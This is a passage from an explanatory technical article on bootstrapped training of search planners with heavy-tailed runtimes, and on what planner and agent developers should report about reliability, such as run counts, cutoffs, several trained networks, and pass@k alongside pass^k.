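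These results show that solutions to easier problems can help a planner solve much harder ones. They don't show how much one lucky solution raises *q* on a left heavy-tailed level, because the studies counted solved levels and did not repeat runs on the full levels to estimate *q*. An experimenter could measure this by making 1,000 short runs on each of several levels, training the network on any solutions found for half of them, and then making another 1,000 runs on every level. An increase from 10 to 30 successes on a level would be too large to attribute to chance. Results on the levels left out of training would show whether the network had learned something general or only memorised the solutions.

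Training of this kind stalls if successes are too rare, as it did for PHS\* without subgoals on the hard CraftWorld problems. Tuero and colleagues' program raised the expansion limit whenever a pass through the training problems solved nothing new, but training still stalled. The method also needs a reliable check of solutions, because the network would learn to repeat any wrong ones that passed.

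### What developers should report

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises several widely used agent benchmarks for reporting success rates from single runs under ideal conditions. For a planner that may have left heavy tails, developers should publish at least:

- the number of runs on each instance, the cutoff, and the runtime of every successful run, with failures recorded as "0 of 200" and not as "unsolvable";
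- the total number of expansions, including those in failed runs, and the time they took on stated hardware;
- the source and amount of randomness, along with the result when it is switched off;
- how they chose the restart cutoff, and the success rate in fresh runs at that cutoff;
- results for several separately trained networks;
- where the test instances came from and how the program checked its solutions.

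Results for each trained network matter because a user may get a typical network rather than the best one. Tuero and colleagues trained each method five times and reported test results for the network that solved the most problems. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but it can hide unreliable training. If each training run has only a 20% chance of producing a good network, the best of five will still be good 67% of the time.

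Agent developers should report pass@*k* and pass^*k* together, and state which actions the agent can't undo. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend testing agents with reworded instructions and with faults such as failed tool calls, and repeating the tests as the surrounding software changes. They argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on how much a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.
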